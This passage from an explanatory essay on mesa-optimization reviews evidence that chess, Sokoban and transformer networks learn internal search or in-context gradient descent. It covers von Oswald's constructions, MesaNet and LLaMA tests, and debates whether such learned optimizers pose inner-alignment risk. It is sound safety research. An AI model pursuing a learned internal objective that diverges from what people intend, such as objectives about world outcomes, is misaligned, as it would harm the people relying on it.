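Pattern recognition could explain more of the evidence from the chess network than one might expect. Suppose the network has learned to recognize positions where giving up a knight lets a rook reach the enemy king. To apply this pattern, it would have to check the square where the rook lands and pass the result to the knight's square. Interventions on the rook's square would then change the first move, and a probe could read the rook's move, even if the network never compared lines of play.

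The two explanations are also compatible. The forgotten puzzles suggest that look-ahead and a habit of safe play compete within the same forward pass, which is close to the mixture *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted for feedforward networks.

Unfamiliar situations should help distinguish a general procedure from stored patterns, because the procedure can still work where the patterns no longer fit. The Sokoban network passed one such test. It was trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but Taufeeque and colleagues ran it on larger ones by replacing its last stage with probes. It solved zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones because activations fade as a path grows longer. In later work, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2, and the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. If the network relied on a collection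 of heuristics for particular arrangements of walls, there would be little reason to expect a single multiplication to have this effect.

A comparable test for chess would change only the activations that represent how a line ends, without changing the board, so that a losing line appears to win by checkmate. A network that searches should then switch to that line's first move, even in positions unlike any in its training, whereas a network that matches patterns should switch only when the altered activations happen to complete a pattern it learned in training. Cruz's experiment with two lines is a step toward this test, but it disrupted good lines in ordinary puzzles instead of making bad lines look good in unfamiliar ones.

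Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. The result would be harder to interpret, because the attention heads that follow each piece's moves have the ordinary rules built into their weights. Any look-ahead would use those rules, so the network would choose badly whether or not it searches.

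## Gradient descent found inside a forward pass

The look-ahead experiments provide little evidence about which objective, if any, the networks use to compare plans. In a much simpler setting, where transformers learn from examples in their input, researchers have found some whose layers carry out gradient descent on an objective we can write down.

Given the text "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Germany:", a language model continues with "Berlin" without being told that the task is to name capitals. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which a model picks up a rule from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers do this by gradient descent. They showed that one attention layer can carry out one gradient step, and that training on simple problems produces such layers.

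### One layer as one gradient step

Suppose a prompt contains the examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a new input x, and the answer should be wx for the number w that best fits the examples. This w is not one of the transformer's own weights. It belongs to a tiny model that exists only during the forward pass. The squared error of this model is

L(w) = ½[(y₁ − wx₁)² + … + (y_N − wx_N)²],

and one step of gradient descent with step size η is

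w → w + η[(y₁ − wx₁)x₁ + … + (y_N − wx_N)x_N].

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.1. The errors are 2 and 4, so the first step raises the weight by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.0, and the prediction for x = 3 becomes 3.0. The errors are now 1 and 2, so the second step adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5, which brings the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Each further step halves the remaining distance to the true value, 6.

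An attention layer can do the same calculation without storing w. Each token produces a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer multiplies the query of one token by the keys of the others to see how well they match, and adds up the values in proportion to the matches. A standard transformer first passes the matches through softmax. A linear attention layer leaves this out, so a token with query q receives

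(k₁ · q)v₁ + … + (k_N · q)v_N.

Now let each example's token hold its input and its remaining error. If the keys and queries are the inputs, and the values are η times the errors, the token for the new input x receives

η[(y₁ − wx₁)x₁ + … + (y_N − wx_N)x_N]x.

This is the change in w times x, which is exactly how much the prediction should change. In the example, it is 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3.0.

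The next layer needs the new errors, so the first layer must also update the examples. It uses the same formula to work out how much the prediction for each example has risen, and subtracts that amount from the error:

| Token | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at x = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Error at x = 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Prediction at x = 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

*Gradient descent in activation space: a tale of two papers*, a sceptical essay on this research, describes the method as updating the data instead of the weights. This suits a transformer because its layers already update tokens. The equivalence is exact only if the attention is linear and the tiny model is linear in its weights, w.

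### What training finds

The construction shows what a transformer could do with the right weights. To see whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems of this kind. They compared its predictions, and how strongly each prediction responded to changes in the new input, with those of one gradient step. The cosine similarity between the two sets of responses reached 1, the highest possible value. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about the work, reports that deeper stacks of linear layers behaved much like the same number of gradient steps, even on unfamiliar inputs.

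The match was looser in networks closer to those used in practice. As *Gradient descent in activation space* points out, deeper linear networks did not fully match plain gradient descent. They matched a variant the researchers named GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step and has extra settings one can adjust until it fits. Networks with softmax attention or added non-linear layers did not reach a similarity of 1, though one came close.

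The essay also calls the one-layer result unsurprising, because such a simple layer can represent few functions. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a supporting proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best possible one-layer model of this type takes a single preconditioned gradient step, meaning a step rescaled differently in different directions. Training therefore produced roughly the best method available to the layer. This makes the result easier to explain, but the layer still learned to do gradient descent.

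These networks had trained on nothing but sets of examples followed by a question. A sequel by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, replaced this with next-token prediction, the task on which language models train. The tokens were lists of numbers, and each sequence followed its own random rule, roughly

s_(t+1) = W s_t + noise,

with a new table W for every sequence. No network could do well by memorizing one W, so it had to work out the rule from the part of the sequence it had already seen. The researchers called the mechanism they found a mesa-optimizer, in explicit reference to Hubinger and colleagues.

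A single linear layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, the team replaced the 3,200 weights of each attention head with a formula with 16 adjustable numbers and lost almost no accuracy. Ordinary transformers with softmax attention first had to assemble their own examples, which their first layer did by copying each item into the next token, so that one token held both an input and the item that followed it. Probes predicted the next item more and more accurately in later layers.

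The team also compared transformers of three and seven layers with three and seven steps of a theoretical algorithm. They had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the networks, yet its errors fell with sequence length in almost the same way as the networks' errors. Two different algorithms can have the same error curve, so this similarity is weaker evidence than the weights of the one-layer network.

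A mistake the networks made is more revealing. The team gave a trained transformer separate examples, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), as the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4. A network that treats every two neighboring numbers as an example will also try to fit the accidental pair (2, 2). The best weight for all three pairs is 14/9, or about 1.56, instead of the 2 that fits the real examples. The transformer's error rose for a while before it fell, and so did the error of an ordinary least-squares fit to the same pairs.

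Researchers disagree about which optimization method the networks learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that it is a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In the worked example, the slope at w = 0 is −10 and the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5, so a second-order method moves the weight by 10/5 = 2 and reaches the right answer in one step. The two accounts are more similar than they sound, because the theoretical algorithm in the 2023 sequel also uses most of its layers to correct for curvature. On either account, the network fits a model to its input by improving it step by step.

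### Whether language models do it

Linear regression is a convenient test because mathematicians know the best answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that this kind of model "deliberately removes language semantics." That omission matters because no examples about France and Japan could teach a model that Berlin is the capital of Germany. They can only indicate which question to answer, and the model must already know the answer. *Gradient descent in activation space* therefore treats in-context learning in language models as mostly a matter of recognizing the task and recalling facts. Gradient descent could help only after the model had turned the task into numbers to fit, and the regression experiments don't show how it would do that.

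Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked for signs of gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They first compared its weights with those of the construction. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, but far fewer of the entries in LLaMA's matrices were close to zero. This is weak evidence against gradient descent in LLaMA, since the matrices for the same calculation in rotated coordinates would have hardly any zeros.

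Their next argument is about the order of the examples. A gradient step on all the examples at once gives the same result whatever their order. But when the team put eight news articles with topic labels into ten different orders, LLaMA's output probabilities changed considerably. Reordering the examples had less effect when the model was trained on them with common variants of gradient descent.

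This rules out the simplest form of the hypothesis, but we wouldn't expect a language model to follow that form exactly. Its attention can't use later tokens, so early examples never receive corrections from later ones. For instance, no single w perfectly fits both (1, 2) and (2, 3). If each example can attend only to itself and those before it, two layers of the construction predict 3.78 for x = 3 with the examples in that order, and 3.84 with the order reversed. A language model could therefore implement gradient descent and still depend somewhat on the order of its examples, although LLaMA's dependence may be too large to explain in this way.

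Shen and colleagues also trained LLaMA on the examples by actual gradient descent, changing either all its weights or only some weights in one layer. They compared the ten most probable tokens with those from the untrained-on-examples model when the examples were in its prompt. Changing the order of the examples in the prompt altered these tokens less than replacing prompting with either method of training. Training also needed far more data. Training on eight news articles gave an accuracy of 42%, and training on 512 gave 69%, about what prompting achieved with a handful.

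These results are good evidence that learning from a prompt is not the same as ordinary training on the same examples. They are weaker evidence about whether the forward pass is training a tiny model held in the activations. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check every part of LLaMA that might contain such a model, and they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

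That question is still open. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports later theoretical analyses in which a transformer that can't look ahead carries out gradient descent on one example after another. Its step size never shrinks, so it may never settle on the best answer. *Context Collapse* lists a rival view, in which the model uses the examples to infer which of its training tasks it is facing. The two views can both be right, because for the linear sequences in the 2023 sequel, the best fit is also the most probable rule. None of this shows that a large language model fits a model by gradient descent when it completes a list of capitals.

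### A layer with the solver built in

Designers can also give a network the solver instead of hoping that training finds one. The 2023 sequel introduced a layer that does this, and *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) made it fast enough for language models with up to a billion weights. The layer keeps two running totals over the tokens it has read,

G = v₁k₁ + … + v_t k_t and H = k₁² + … + k_t²,

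and answers a query q with (G/H)q. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), G is 10 and H is 5, so the layer predicts (10/5) × 3 = 6 in a single step. The real layer adds a constant to H, which discourages extreme fits, and can give less weight to older tokens. With a constant of 1, the prediction would be (10/6) × 3 = 5.

In a language model the keys are long lists of numbers, so H is a table and the division becomes a set of linear equations. The layer solves them with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an estimate step by step. Unlike the layers of an ordinary transformer, the solver can repeat its steps until the remaining error is small. A model that normally took 30 steps did equally well with a stopping rule that needed about 9 on average.

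The largest model, trained on 50 billion tokens, predicted text about as well as a transformer of the same size. It was better at unscrambling words when given examples in the prompt (10.1% against 7.0%), but much worse at finding information from earlier in the text (41.8% against 52.3%). Running it also takes more computation than running other recurrent designs.

As with the energy-based models, people wrote the solver, but training determines the keys and values, and therefore the fitting problem each layer solves. Von Oswald and colleagues relate this to mesa-optimization because training produces the objectives, though not the optimizers.

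### Whether it meets the definition

When the 2022 results appeared, a researcher known as davidad called them "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice." The case for this rests on the 2019 definition, which requires a search through candidates and an explicitly represented objective. Here the candidates are the values of w, each step uses the current value's errors to choose the next value, and nobody programmed the network to do this.

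In a comment quoted in the same forum post, nostalgebraist replied that calling such a network an optimizer is "vacuous" if it can't adapt to a different objective, since any program can be described as maximizing something. The layer can compute the slope of the squared error but has no general method for finding slopes. If the objective were the sum of the absolute errors, each error would affect the step only through its sign, and the first step in the example would be 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3 instead of 1.0. A linear attention layer can't compute signs, so changing its weights couldn't adapt it to this objective.

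The objection is right about the layer's form, since *MesaNet* notes that linear attention always amounts to a gradient step on −v(wk), whatever the keys and values are. Even an untrained layer therefore does gradient descent in this sense, on an objective that has no minimum unless one adds a penalty for large w. The trained layer differs because its values are errors measured against the answers in the prompt, and training had to produce that setup.

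The ability to switch to another kind of objective is too strict as a general requirement, though, because it would exclude Flint's square-root program. Like that program, the layer accepts a new target of the same kind. If the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same weights move w toward 3. The total error appears nowhere in the network, but the error on each example does, and each one affects the next step. Unless "explicitly represented" is read in the strictest way, these networks meet the 2019 definition. They meet it more literally than the Sokoban network, whose tendency to choose short paths comes from how fast paths grow.

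### Objectives about the world

Other commenters accepted that the networks optimize but doubted that this matters for safety. They thought the danger comes from objectives about consequences in the world, and that fitting a line to some numbers is not such an objective.

Suppose a network predicts a greenhouse's next temperature by fitting a line to past temperatures. It scores each line by its error on readings already in the prompt, which nothing it does to the greenhouse could change. A network that chooses when to open the windows by comparing the temperatures it predicts would follow is scoring the effects of its own actions. If its target is wrong, it would favor actions that bring about the wrong temperature, whereas the first network can only make a bad forecast.

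*Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* makes this distinction between optimizing for a goal and running a search as part of a task, though its author admits to being confused about the matter. The essay argues that training on fixed data with known answers favors running a search, which is the harmless kind. A search can be a short and widely useful part of an algorithm, but having a goal in the outside world would not improve the model's score. Reinforcement learning is different because the system earns its reward by acting.

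One reader of the essay objected that a system able to solve hard problems in one area would in practice also be a powerful optimizer in others. The author replied that a model trained to answer questions should fail on a strange question by answering badly, not by starting to change the world. But the author made an exception for a model trained to keep a conversation going well, since its words affect what it reads next. Many current language models are trained on conversations or on tasks in which they act, so this exception applies to them.

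The distinction also applies more to whole systems than to single components. The greenhouse controller might fit a line to past readings and then use it to compare its options. The fit would be as harmless as before, but it would make the controller better at reaching its target, whatever that was.

Even a harmless internal objective can differ from what people want. Throughout the transformer's training, all neighboring items were examples of the rule, so fitting them worked. In the new task, it also fitted the accidental pair (2, 2), which improved the fit under its internal objective but made its answer worse. This is a very small instance of the inner alignment problem.

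Language models can often improve an answer if the prompt contains their earlier attempts with a score for each. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) prove in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* that attention can combine such attempts in proportion to their scores, much as the REINFORCE algorithm does in reinforcement learning. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. If the scores measured profits or clicks, the forward pass would take a step toward increasing them. It still would not predict an answer's effects on the world, and whoever writes the prompt would supply the objective.

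The regression networks show that training can produce an optimization procedure in a feedforward network. They are also consistent with the expectation that repeated steps are easiest to learn when each step is useful by itself. But they support only a limited conclusion about risk, because they give no reason to think that a learned procedure will have an objective about the world.

### What follows for a classifier

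An ordinary image classifier receives one picture and no labelled examples. In the construction, the correction is a sum over the examples, so without examples it is zero and the prediction doesn't change. The classifier's weights already contain whatever rule connects pictures to labels. A vision transformer has one token for each patch, and a layer could in principle fit some patches to others. The regression experiments give no evidence that this happens, and such fitting would concern the patches, not the choice of label.

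A network has something to fit if its prompt contains several labelled pictures, perhaps of two species it has never seen, followed by a picture to classify. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, in which each example's error corrects the prediction for a new input according to how similar the two inputs are. A network that worked this way would be both an image classifier and, by the 2019 definition, a mesa-optimizer. Its objective would be to fit the labels in the prompt, so it would learn the two species' names equally well if someone swapped them.
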